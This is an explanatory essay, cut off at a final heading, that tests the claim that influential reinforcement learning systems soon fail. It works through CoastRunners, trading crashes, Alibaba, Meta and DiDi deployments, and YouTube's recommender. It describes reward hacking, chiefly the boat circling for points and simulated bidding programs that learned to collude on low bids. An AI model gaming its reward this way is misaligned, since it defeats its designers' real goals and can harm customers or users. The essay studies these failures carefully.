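# The failure record of deployed reinforcement learning systems, and what it says about advanced AI

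## What the claim says and what counts as a case

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program acts and receives a number that rates how things went. Training then makes the actions that led to higher numbers more likely. RL's best-known early successes came in board games and video games, but companies soon found practical uses for it. *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) lists Facebook notifications, the cooling of Google's data centres and electronic trading at J.P. Morgan among the first. Developers have since used it to tune chatbots and to train AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer.

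Some people argue that whenever an RL system has influence over people or markets, it soon goes wrong, and that this is evidence about how more capable AI will behave. Unlike most arguments about future AI, this one rests on past events, so it should be possible to check. Checking it takes some preparation, because people state the claim in versions of very different strength and several of their supporting examples don't involve RL.

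### How reinforcement learning works

RL deals with sequences of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic setup as a loop between a program and its environment, which is whatever the program acts on, such as a game, a building's cooling plant or the visitors to a website. The program receives an observation, and a rule called the policy maps that observation to an action. The environment changes in response and sends back a new observation and a reward, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a single number for how well things are going.

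Early policies were large tables with an entry for every situation. Most interesting problems have far too many situations for a table, so researchers replaced it with a neural network. Reinforcement learning that uses a neural network is called deep RL. Textbooks call the program an "agent". Whittlestone and colleagues note that the word doesn't imply awareness or responsibility, only that the human designer is one step removed from choosing the program's actions.

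Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less. The standard formula, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives it, is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With $\gamma$ near 0 the program is short-sighted and goes for immediate reward; with $\gamma$ near 1, in the words of *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), it becomes "more far-sighted". Since the environment is partly random, what training tries to raise is the return on average.

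In this example with invented numbers, a news site can give a story either a plain headline or a clickbait one. Of every 100 readers shown the clickbait headline, 12 click, but only 3 would later say the article was worth their time. Of every 100 shown the plain headline, 8 click and 6 would say so. The owners want satisfied readers, but surveys are expensive and the server already logs clicks, so they use clicks as the reward.

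At first the program shows each headline half the time. After a few thousand readers, the bait is ahead in the tally. Each update shifts the policy further towards it, and soon almost everyone gets bait. With every part of the software working, the site now has 50% more clicks than plain headlines would have brought, but half as many satisfied readers.

A program like this, which learns only which action brings the most immediate reward, is a bandit, the simplest form of RL. Planning ahead could have protected the readers only if bait eventually lost clicks. Suppose readers grow wary of it, so that a site which always uses bait gets 12 clicks per hundred in the first week and 6 in every week after that, while plain headlines bring a steady 8. Bait still has the higher return at $\gamma = 0.5$, 18 against 16, but plain headlines overtake it once $\gamma$ passes two thirds, and at $\gamma =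 0.9$ they lead by 80 to 66. If bait forms a habit instead, and clicks rise to 14 from the second week, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ bait returns 138 against the same 80, and its lead grows as the program gives more weight to the future.

### The boat race

Before companies used RL on any scale, most people in the field got their picture of its failures from a video game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described what happened when they trained a program to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. Human players aim to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

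The program found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a wide circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The program still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

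This is the standard example of reward hacking, which means obtaining a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, still opened his talk with it nine years later. On his definition, reward hacking happens when a system pursues a stand-in for the goal within one range of behaviour and ends up doing worse at the true objective outside that range. That fits the boat well. People who play the game as a race pick up points as they go, so among them score and progress rise together, and the assumption looked safe until a program left the range of things that people do. Google DeepMind (2020) put the same point in technical language: intermediate rewards, which designers add to make a task easier to learn, can change which policy is best. (The description is slightly off for this case, since the points came with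 the game and nobody at OpenAI added them.)

Clark and Amodei concluded only that it is often hard to write down exactly what one wants, so designers use "imperfect but easily measured proxies", which often works well but sometimes leads to undesired or even dangerous actions. They suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling. Chatbot makers later tried this remedy on a very large scale.

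Others extended the idea from games to companies. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, a blog post by an RL researcher, used the boat as its famous example and then pointed to YouTube and Facebook, which had both begun to use RL. It also contains the best early argument for expecting trouble soon. Physics limits how quickly a robot can make mistakes, and a robot trained in simulation often can't exploit the simulator's quirks in the real world. A program on the internet, by contrast, acts in the same environment it learns from and gets feedback as fast as the servers can deliver it.

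Whittlestone and colleagues listed more worries and were less sure about the timing. They expected human oversight to get harder, because a system that runs a building or a city service may make hundreds of small decisions faster than anyone can review them. They expected trial and error itself to cause safety problems, since a program has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. They thought a slightly wrong reward could do damage that nobody noticed until it was too late. They also foresaw pressure to collect more data about people, use of the technique for manipulation, and effects on jobs. They expected large benefits too, and none of these worries amounts to a forecast that deployed systems would generally fail.

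They also explained that there was so little to observe at the time because deep RL works best with a well-defined environment, a reward that is hard to game, plenty of data and a lot of computing power, which are rarely all available at once. If that is right, the earliest deployments were probably in easy settings, and a lack of failures among them would be weak evidence about harder ones.

### Three strengths of the claim

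"Fail" has to mean more than disappoint. A pricing program fails if it harms customers or defeats the purpose it was built for, but not if it only earns less than its owners hoped. "Soon" can reasonably mean within a year or so of the system getting real influence. It matters whether that time is measured to the start of the harm or to its discovery, because a system might do damage from its first day and go unnoticed for five years.

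Taken literally, "whenever" means that *every* influential RL system fails soon. A single system would refute this if it affected many people or a lot of money for years and did no significant harm, with someone in a position to notice any. Few people would defend this strong version of the claim if pressed, but people do say it, and it would be the most alarming version if true.

A more careful version of the claim is that *most* such systems fail soon. Neither one success nor a collection of failures can settle this. Testing it requires a list of deployments chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a count of how many failed within the period. If fewer than half did, the claim is false. Such a list is hard to make because companies publish their successes, journalists and regulators publish failures, and many firms never reveal whether a product uses RL at all. The evidence could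 easily turn out to support neither the claim nor its denial.

The weakest version holds that *some* systems fail in ways that follow from their reward. Two or three well-documented cases would be enough to support it, although researchers remarked in 2023 that real-world examples were still scarce. Refuting it would require showing that each supposed case had some other cause, or that the harm persisted when the developers changed the reward. Some systems fail in any technology, so this version is useful only because it ties the failures to the reward. If that link holds, anyone who knows what a system is rewarded for can make a decent guess in advance about how it will go wrong, as with the headlines above.

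### Three tests for a case

To count as a case for the claim, an incident has to pass three tests:

1. RL trained the policy.
2. The policy's actions affected people or markets outside the laboratory.
3. The harm can be traced to what the training rewarded.

The answer to each question can be confirmed, probable or unknown. "Confirmed" requires direct evidence, such as the developer's own technical account, a regulator's findings or an experiment. "Probable" means indirect signs agree and no better explanation is available. "Unknown" means the public evidence would look much the same whether the answer was yes or no. If the evidence shows that the answer is no, the incident does not count as a case, however alarming it was.

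The boat race does not count as a case. RL trained the program and the score explains the circling, so two of the answers are confirmed, but it happened inside a game at OpenAI and hurt nobody. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still lists it and gives its timing as "post-deployment". Anyone who counted failures by counting catalogue entries would therefore include a laboratory anecdote as a failure of a deployed system.

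Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter, presents the opposite problem. Its effect on the public is confirmed, because it reproduced thousands of offensive tweets before Microsoft withdrew it. Whittlestone and colleagues use it as an example of the dangers of learning by interaction, but concede in a footnote that nobody outside Microsoft knows what kind of algorithm it ran on. We therefore don't know whether Tay used RL or whether its tweets were linked to a reward.

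Tracing the harm to its cause is usually the hardest part. The most convincing evidence comes from an A/B test, in which the company assigns some users to the old system and some to the new one, or from the harm going away after the reward is changed. Timing alone is much weaker evidence. For instance, Interconnects noted that YouTube's RL system launched around the time of some disturbing search queries connected with YouTube Kids in 2018. That might be a reason to investigate, but on its own it leaves the cause "unknown".

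A failure of the reward is different from a bug, an attack, misuse or a bad instruction. On the news site, it would be a bug if a technician forgot to update one server and it kept showing last year's headlines. It would be an attack if a rival paid people to click on nonsense until the policy favoured nonsense. It would be misuse if the owners used the system to push a fraudulent investment, and a bad instruction if an editor ordered it to show only gambling stories. In the original example, everyone did their job, and readers still got clickbait because the site rewarded clicks. These categories can overlap. The rival's attack, for example, works only because the site rewards clicks, and an account of such a mixed case should include both causes.

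Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, give a reason to doubt that reward failures can be separated from organisational ones. They reviewed real accidents and found that the reported causes were rarely technical malfunctions. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture", because managers could check on operators afterwards but rarely did. Similarly, one could argue that every reward failure is also an organisational failure, because people choose the rewards and leave them in place when complaints come in.

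That is true, so a reward is seldom the *whole* cause. But we can still ask whether the harm would have gone away if the same people, just as careless, had rewarded something else. It would have for the news site, but in Tempe no change of reward would have made the operator watch the road.

How a failure unfolds also depends on whether the system keeps learning after release. Online learners go on updating their policy from live results, while other systems run a fixed policy that the developers trained beforehand. Developers can test a fixed policy before release, and its faults don't change while they look for them, although it may do badly when the world changes. An online learner can drift away from the behavior the developers tested, its users can push it into new behavior, and its trial and error happens on real people. Whittlestone and colleagues expected the first deployments to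 be mostly fixed and the most influential later ones to keep learning. An online learner that gets worse every week is a different kind of evidence from a fixed policy that was bad from the start, even if the headlines are similar.

### Two famous incidents without reinforcement learning

Two financial disasters that people often cite as examples of learning machines used in markets fail the first test, because nobody had trained the programs responsible. Both did do real damage outside the laboratory.

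On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars after 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight's order router still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. In July 2012 the firm installed new software that reused the old switch for Power Peg, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. When the market opened, that server took in 212 customer orders and kept sending out trades for them after they had been filled, resulting in about 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg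 disabled", and nobody acted on them. The failure was a bug in code written entirely by hand, and involved no policy learned from rewards.

The selling program in the official account of the flash crash of 6 May 2010 followed a fixed rule, although the crash looks more like RL at first sight. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, and about a trillion dollars of market value briefly disappeared (CNNMoney, 2010). *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) still cites the crash as a precedent for what AI trading systems might do. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report at length. According to that report, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about 4.1 billion dollars. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however fast. In a nervous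 market, heavy selling raised the volume, which led the program to sell more. It sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes. Then the exchange's automatic safeguard halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

The program had something like an observation (the last minute's volume) and an action (how much to sell), but a person had fixed the 9% in advance. It received no reward and would have followed the same rule however many crashes it went through. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of the US futures regulator, said there was "no one culprit". Other firms' programs also traded that afternoon, and whether any of them had learned their behaviour is unknown. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-frequency traders kept to the same trading pattern as prices fell, which does not suggest that a learned policy malfunctioned.

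The fund's program in the flash crash used no machine learning. Someone who holds the claim could reply that the crash still supports it, since the fund gave a fast program a crude target that ignored the price, which was what everybody cared about. That description is fair, and it is a decent argument for caution about automated targets in general, but it applies equally to programs with and without machine learning.

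## Business systems from 2015 onwards: bidding, dispatch, pricing, stock and cooling

From 2015 onwards, companies used trained policies to set prices, place bids and control machines. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that such uses were rare and mostly poorly documented. He treats a deployment as confirmed only if there is a written record of what the program controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards surrounded it and how the firm measured its effects.

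Rawat's table of confirmed deployments covers nine areas: recommendations, notifications, advertising bids, ride dispatch, stock ordering, video compression, chip layout, building cooling and the tuning of language models. He separates chip layout and language models from the rest because RL is used to develop those products but not to run them. He leaves out Google's data centres, which Whittlestone and colleagues list among the first uses of deep RL, because he wants a first-hand public source showing that RL, rather than ordinary prediction software, ran the cooling there.

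These are the main business systems he describes, leaving out recommenders:

| System | Reward | What the program chose | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanting hotels, Shanghai, 2015 | Booking payments, less cancellations | Average discount: 10%, 20% or 30% | Five hotels against a weighted mix of others | Revenue per available room up 11.8% |
| Alibaba search ads, 2018 | Value of purchases | A bid multiplier for each hour | A/B tests | 6% to 35% more purchases for the money |
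| Tmall prices, from 2018 | Revenue or profit per visitor | Each product's daily price | Similar products priced by staff | Better than staff on both measures |
| Facebook notifications, reported 2018 | Activity, less a charge per message | Send or drop | A/B test | More activity |
| DiDi dispatch, reported 2022 | Drivers' fares | The value of having a driver in each place | Old and new systems in turn, five cities | Driver income up 1.3% |
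| Building cooling, reported 2022 | Less energy used | Temperature and equipment settings | Old and new systems on alternate days, two sites | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Meta ad bidding, reported 2023 | Value of auctions won | Settings of an existing bidding rule | Two one-week A/B tests | Up 0.17% and 0.16% |
| DeepStock, Alibaba, 2024–2025 | Few empty shelves, little idle stock | Order quantities | A pilot, then comparison with a simulation of the old system | One or two days' less stock |

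### Setting prices

A budget hotel has to decide how many of a night's rooms to release to members, travel agencies and direct bookers, each of whom gets a different discount. Managers at the Hanting chain would not act on an allocation they couldn't explain, so the reinforcement learning program recommended only the average discount, and a conventional optimiser divided the rooms to match. The program updated its policy every day from live bookings. One time in ten it tried a random discount, but never more than one step away from its current best estimate.

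The gain in revenue per room was statistically significant, and the chain adopted the system. Some hotels increased revenue by filling more rooms and others by charging more. The difference doesn't matter to the owners but might matter to guests, and the trial measured only the results for hotels.

In July 2018, Alibaba began a pricing experiment on Tmall, its large online shopping site. *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the difficulty of choosing a reward. Raw revenue did not work because swings in the number of visitors hid any effect of the price. Revenue per visitor worked for luxury goods, but for everyday goods it varied too much for training to converge, so the team rewarded the change in revenue per visitor instead.

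The researchers who tested reinforcement learning for pricing on Tmall had no simulator of shoppers, and a program that started from scratch would have lost money while it learned. They therefore trained it first on past decisions by Tmall's pricing staff and kept every price within the product's past range. They couldn't run an A/B test because showing two customers different prices at the same moment is illegal, so they compared products matched by brand, category and sales pattern.

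In a two-week clearance sale, the program priced 500 luxury items while staff priced 2,000 similar ones. The staff cut prices below cost and lost money on average, while the program made a profit on most days. The program sold at a loss on one day, and both revenue and profit per visitor were higher for the rest of the sale. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a short-term loss that produced later gains, the kind of planning RL is meant to provide, but one such day could easily be luck.

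On everyday goods, the program scored about 5 on an index where the staff scored 1. The index tracks year-on-year growth in revenue per visitor, so a score of 5 doesn't mean five times the revenue. The staff were also a weak baseline, because they typically set a price at the start of the month and changed it only where revenue was disappointing.

### Alibaba's bidders and their competitors

Advertisers on Alibaba's shopping search bid to appear when someone types a keyword. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, built a program to bid for them. Every hour it looks at the remaining budget, the time and recent totals such as clicks and costs, and picks one of 100 values for a multiplier $\alpha$. In each auction during that hour the bid is then

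$$\text{bid} = \alpha \times \text{predicted chance of a purchase}$$

The reward is the value of purchases from the ad, with daily spending held fixed. The system decides only once an hour, and a rival design that decided auction by auction did far worse. That design beat the old bidding method by 250% on the day it trained on but lost to it by 10% on another day. It had memorised one day's noise, whereas hourly totals change little from day to day.

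Zhao and colleagues trained this system in a simulator built from auction logs, although Rawat describes it as learning online. They couldn't afford much random bidding on the live site. They then ran two live tests. In the first, ten advertisers with no keywords in common got 35.04% more purchases for the same money than the old method would have brought them, though one of the ten did 9.79% worse. The plain average of the ten published results is about 29%, and the paper doesn't explain why this is lower. In the second test, on 5 February 2018, a thousand advertisers used the program, and the gain was only 6.29%.

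Zhao and colleagues say only that competition among the ads "could be" the reason. The two tests also used different sets of ads, so the drop from 35% to 6% isn't a clean measurement. But a small example with invented numbers shows why we should expect a drop.

Suppose every advertiser has 100 yuan a day to spend. A click costs 1 yuan at any hour, but 1 in 25 evening clicks leads to a purchase, compared with 1 in 50 morning clicks. An advertiser who splits the budget evenly gets one purchase in the morning and two in the evening. A program that detects the pattern and spends the whole budget in the evening gets four, a third more. One advertiser making this change hardly affects the price of a click, so it does get the extra purchase.

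If every advertiser uses the same program, all the money moves to the evening. The number of evening clicks stays the same, so their price doubles. Each advertiser now buys 50 clicks and gets two purchases, fewer than before anyone used the program. Morning clicks have meanwhile become very cheap, so some of the money moves back. Prices settle when a yuan yields the same number of purchases at either time, with morning clicks at about 0.67 yuan and evening clicks at about 1.33. Each advertiser is then back at three purchases, because the higher evening price has cancelled the gain.

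Each program in this example works correctly, raising its own reward given what the others are doing, but what it learned about prices stops being true once the others learn it too. The thousand real advertisers kept some of their gain, presumably because they weren't identical and many other advertisers on the site still bid the old way.

To remedy this, Zhao and colleagues added a shared term to the reward, so that each program earned credit for the total purchases across all programs as well as for its own. Suppose advertiser A turns 1 click in 25 into a purchase and advertiser B turns 1 in 10, with purchases of equal value. If A outbids B for a click, A gains 0.04 purchases on average, but the group loses 0.06 because B would have gained 0.10. If the two terms count equally, A's reward is −0.02, so A's program learns not to outbid B for that click. The thousand advertisers gained 13.01%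 with the shared term, about double the 6.29% without it. This comparison is more trustworthy than the earlier one because the ads and the day were the same.

Shared rewards caused a different problem in later work at Alibaba. In *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2021) simulated an auction with two bidding programs. When each program bid for itself, the one with the larger budget bought most of the slots. When both received the joint total as their only reward, the slots went more often to the bidder that valued them more, and with ample budgets the total value rose from about 57 to 64. But the auction's revenue fell from between 69 and 85 to 30 or less, because the programs had learned to save their budgets by bidding low.

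Wen and colleagues responded by training additional programs to set a minimum bid for each bidder. Similarly, *Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial Sponsored Search* (2021) reports that earlier cooperative designs let advertisers collude on extremely low prices, and adds a constraint that protects the platform's revenue.

This is a clear case of reward hacking by bidding programs, found in simulation before it could do harm. Alibaba had good reason to look for it because its own money was at stake, whereas a firm whose pricing programs collude at shoppers' expense has no such motive.

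### Meta: the cost of exploring

Meta also runs programs that bid on advertisers' behalf. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, warn that even a slightly worse policy could lose the company millions of dollars within hours. They therefore kept the existing bidding rule and used RL only to tune its roughly two dozen settings. During training they used a neural network to estimate how good each bid was, then discarded the network and deployed the old rule with the new settings.

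The training still needed data on what happens when bids differ from the usual ones. For two weeks, Meta added random noise of around 5% to the bids on part of its traffic. According to Rawat's account, this lowered performance by about half a percent, and the platform would probably not have accepted a larger drop. Part of the loss was other people's money. The tuned rule then gained 0.17% and 0.16% in two tests of about 50 billion ad displays each. If the loss and the gains refer to the same measure, the gains would have made up for the loss within six weeks, even if Meta had added the noise to all its traffic.

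Meta's notification filter had more to do with people's behaviour. *Horizon* (2018), which presents Facebook's in-house RL software, reports that the company's older models predicted whether someone would click on a notification but missed any later effects. The RL filter estimated the long-run reward from sending each notification and from dropping it, and sent the notification if sending was better by a large enough margin. Interactions and activity on Facebook raised the reward, and each notification sent lowered it.

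In the A/B test, the program performed as well as the old system at first, then overtook it as it retrained each day on its own results. Two things kept it from flooding people with messages. It received a penalty for each message, and a separate controller kept adjusting the threshold so that the program sent and dropped notifications in about the same proportions as the old system. As a result, the program mostly decided *which* messages went out and had little effect on how many.

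### Dispatch, cooling and border tests

DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, matches drivers to passengers every two seconds with a standard algorithm that looks for the assignment with the highest total score. One part of the score is an RL estimate of how much a driver in a given place can expect to earn during the rest of the day. A trip that ends in a busy district therefore scores higher than one with the same fare that ends in a quiet suburb. The system learns online, updating its estimates from live fares.

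In its two-week test, DiDi switched between the new and old systems every three hours. Average driver income rose, but the average weights each city by its number of calls. In one small city, with under 4% of the calls, driver income fell by 0.74%. Rawat gives no margin of error for individual cities, so this may be noise. If the fall is real, it is poor performance on what the reward measured, not reward hacking. Switching might also hide some of the new system's effect, good or bad, because drivers are still where one system sent them when the other takes over.

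A cooling controller rewarded only for saving energy could simply stop cooling the building. DeepMind's controller, tested with the equipment maker Trane, could not do this because the engineers treated comfort as a limit instead of including it in the reward. The program considers many possible settings, rejects any that might break a limit after allowing for its own uncertainty, and picks the most energy-efficient of the rest. If no setting passes, the building's old control system takes over. In two tests, comfort stayed within limits about as often as before. Both tests ran in milder seasons, when the equipment has more spare capacity and saving energy is easier, so a full year would probably show smaller savings.

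Rawat's list includes no healthcare, but reinforcement learning had at least one public-health use. In the summer of 2020 Greece used a bandit called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test for Covid-19. Eva gave most of the scarce tests to groups with high recent infection rates and some to groups with little data, and it learned from the results as they came back. Bastani and colleagues, who helped build it, reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. They modelled the random-testing result because Greece didn't run the two methods side by side.

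### Did RL behave well, or did firms hold it back?

In these systems, the program makes one kind of decision, and usually an older rule or optimiser turns it into action within fixed limits. Some also have a fallback. Rawat reaches the same conclusion from his cases, and describes the typical result as a measured improvement of one or two percent in a system that already worked.

Training away from live customers is often part of this approach, but it can't be the whole explanation. The systems used by the hotels, DiDi and the Greek border all learned from live results, and Facebook retrained its filter every day.

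The designers also foresaw the obvious ways to cheat and blocked them. A bidding program could win more auctions by spending more, so they fixed its budget. A stock program could avoid empty shelves by filling the warehouse, so they penalized idle stock. These cheats were easy to foresee because the rewards were close to what the owners wanted. An electricity meter is a much better guide to energy use than clicks are to a reader's satisfaction. A program that recommends articles can also change its readers' habits, a problem that doesn't arise in running a cooling plant.

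Still, there is plenty of evidence that firms limited their use of RL. Korenkevych and colleagues write that learned bidding policies beat hand-made rules in published studies, but that consumer technology companies haven't widely adopted them because advertisers want policies that are safe and easy to understand. On Taobao, another Alibaba site, researchers designed a program to influence both the ranking and the price of new products, but only the ranking part had any effect in the live system. The only financial examples in Rawat's chapter are tests on historical data.

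The clearest example of RL staying out of use is in the software that runs data centres. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines programs that decide how many copies of an online service to run and where to put them. After more than a decade of research, operators still use hand-tuned controllers. The usual explanation is that learned policies break down when data arrive late or the workload changes. Khilji and colleagues registered nine predictions of this kind in advance, and seven failed.

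That doesn't show that the learned policies are robust, because in several tests the conventional controller used for comparison broke down. With delayed data, one learned policy beat the simple controller supplied with its simulator by 965 cost units, but it beat a controller like the ones operators actually use by only 23. So operators may have said no because there was little to gain rather than because they feared failure.

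These systems reached a huge number of people but had little discretion over what to do to them. DiDi's dispatch system handles tens of millions of orders a day, and Meta's bidder spent advertisers' money across billions of ad displays. If influence means reach, they are strong evidence against the claim that every influential RL system soon fails. A defender of the claim could reply that real influence means discretion, in which case most of these systems hardly test it. That reading is more relevant to advanced AI, but anyone who adopts it has to drop the word "whenever" from the claim and say how much discretion is too much.

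DeepStock comes closest to having wide discretion. It decides how much of each product Alibaba should reorder, and by October 2025 it covered all Tmall products, more than 100,000 of them, in about twenty main warehouses. The network doesn't name an order directly. It picks a target stock level, and the order is the target minus whatever is already on the shelves or on its way:

$$\text{order} = \max(\text{target} - \text{stock on hand and arriving},\ 0)$$

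This makes sensible behaviour easier to learn, but the network could in principle still produce any order by choosing its targets. A pilot in July 2024, on a hand-picked tenth of the international products, cut the time stock spent in the warehouse by 9.5 days. At the full rollout in April 2025, the reduction was one day for international products and two for domestic ones, and products didn't run out more often than before. As with the ad bidders, the impressive first figure came from a small and favourable group. Alibaba puts the total reduction in stock at about 350 million yuan. If those results last, DeepStock is a good counterexample to the claim, but it had been running in full for only about half a year, and the evidence is a preprint that leaves out details for confidentiality.

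Rawat's cases are also weak evidence that narrow control *causes* success. He requires documented safeguards before he accepts a deployment, so carefully built systems are more likely to get onto his list. Nearly everything on the list worked, so there are almost no failures to compare. To show that narrowness made the difference, we would also need to know how many narrow systems failed, and companies rarely write papers about those.

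Most of what we know about these systems comes from the firms that ran them. Alibaba's policy stopped Zhao and colleagues from publishing absolute figures, and their live test of a thousand advertisers lasted one day. DiDi's main result after full deployment is a 5.3% improvement in a measure that the company doesn't name. The published results also mostly cover effects on the firm or its paying customers. Zhao and colleagues don't report what happened to advertisers outside their test, who may have lost the clicks that the program won, and Liu and colleagues don't measure whether shoppers were better off. This gap matters most for Facebook's notifications, because activity on Facebook raised the reward whether or not people were glad to be brought back.

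## Recommenders from 2018 onwards: YouTube and the charge that the system changes its users

Facebook's notification filter chose which messages would bring people back to the site. A recommender chooses what people see once they are on a site, and what they see may change what they later want to see. Critics say RL systems learn to take advantage of this, and they usually have in mind YouTube, which has used RL since about 2018. Google's engineers published an unusually full account of YouTube's system.

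### How YouTube's system learns

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy that nominates videos for YouTube's home page and for the panel beside a playing video. Many other programs also nominate videos, and a separate model ranks all the nominations before users see them, so the policy only partly determines what appears on the page.

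The state is a list of numbers, $s$, that summarises one user's history. A neural network updates it when the user responds to a recommendation, and ignores videos the user passed over. The action is a video, out of millions. Each video $a$ has its own list of numbers, $v_a$, and the policy picks it with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{s \cdot v_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{s \cdot v_{a'}}}$$

The better a video's numbers match the user's, the more likely the policy is to pick it.

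The reward depends on what the user does with the video, and is zero if they don't click. Training then adds up the rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours, so a video also gets credit for what the user goes on to watch afterwards. For each video in the logs, the training method, called REINFORCE, changes the policy's settings $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

$$R \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

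where $R$ is the total reward over those hours. The second factor is the direction in which to move the settings to make that video more likely for that user, and $R$ determines the size of the step. If the reward were simply minutes watched, a video followed by two hours of viewing would get twelve times the push of one followed by ten minutes. The rule makes no forecast and only looks back at what followed each choice.

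Most of the logs come from older versions of the policy or from other recommenders on the site, which biases training towards whatever those programs used to show. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation with ten videos, where the first earns a reward of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 10. The old recommender shows the worst video ten times as often as the best. A new policy trained on its logs without correction picks each video in proportion to its reward times how often the old recommender showed it. The best video then gets less than 5% of the recommendations, and two mediocre ones get about 14% each.

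To correct for this, they multiply each update by

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ is the older programs' probability of showing the video, which a second part of the network estimates. If the new policy would show a video four times as often as the old ones did, each logged example of it counts four times. With this weight, the simulated policy settles on the best video. An exact correction would also multiply in the ratios for every later step, but such products can become enormous. Chen and colleagues therefore use only the ratio for the video itself, and cap it at about 20.

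The other correction is needed because YouTube shows a page of videos at a time. The rule so far pushes up the single best video until it has nearly all the probability, and the policy loses track of which one is second best. If the policy draws $K$ videos for a page, the chance that a given one appears somewhere on it is $1-(1-\pi)^K$. Training to raise *that* chance multiplies each update by

$$K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

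With $K = 16$, the multiplier is almost 16 for a video that the policy hardly ever picks, 3.3 for one that it picks 10% of the time, and less than 0.1 for one that it picks 30% of the time. Once a video is likely to be on the page, training almost stops raising its probability, so other videos can move up.

### What the live tests measured

Chen and colleagues tested these parts one after another on YouTube's users. Letting the policy choose partly at random and training it on the results raised watch time by 0.07%. The correction for logged data made no significant difference to watch time, but people watched 0.53% more videos, and the share of nominations from outside the videos previously nominated most often nearly tripled. The correction for whole pages raised watch time by 0.85%, while the number of videos watched fell slightly.

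They took the extra videos in the second test as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment". They also counted it as an improvement when people in the third test watched fewer videos for longer. They report no measure of whether people were later glad they had spent the time.

The 0.85% gain came from a better way of filling a page. It can't be credited to planning ahead, because in every test both groups had the same reward, covering the same window of several hours. Testing whether it helps to count later behaviour would have required running the same system with only the immediate reward, and the paper reports no such test.

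In 2019 Ie and colleagues, another team at Google, tested a different RL method on YouTube. They compared SlateQ, which takes later engagement into account, with a ranker that considered only immediate engagement, and reported that SlateQ got more engagement. So planning ahead probably can raise engagement on YouTube. But it could do so without changing anyone's tastes, because a video that introduces someone to a good series would also get credit when they watch later episodes.

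### How YouTube became the public example

In June 2019 Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* published "The Making of a YouTube Radical", about a young man named Caleb Cain who had spent years watching far-right videos. Roose described the RL system as "a kind of long-term addiction machine". He also reported a talk in which Minmin Chen, the paper's first author, called the system YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said that it could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used the system but disputed that it was the most successful launch. He said it made recommendations more accurate by reducing a bias towards popular videos.

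Ronald Williams gave the name "Reinforce" to a general training method in 1992, long before YouTube existed. The name refers to reinforcing the program's choices, but to a newspaper reader it sounds like a product designed to reinforce people's beliefs or habits. It is correct to object that journalists misread the name, but this doesn't address Roose's main worry, which was about training a recommender to raise engagement over time.

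Chen's remark is easy to misread in a similar way. The "state" is only the program's list of numbers for the user, so any click changes it. She was contrasting this with familiar content, which fits the near-tripling of nominations from outside the old favourites. But the system could still be changing users' tastes, since that would change the same numbers.

Cain's own story is poor evidence against the RL system. He had begun watching far-right videos about four years before it launched. Roose reports that left-wing critics of those channels began to appear in Cain's recommendations in 2018, and that their videos helped draw him away.

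### Russell's argument about predictable users

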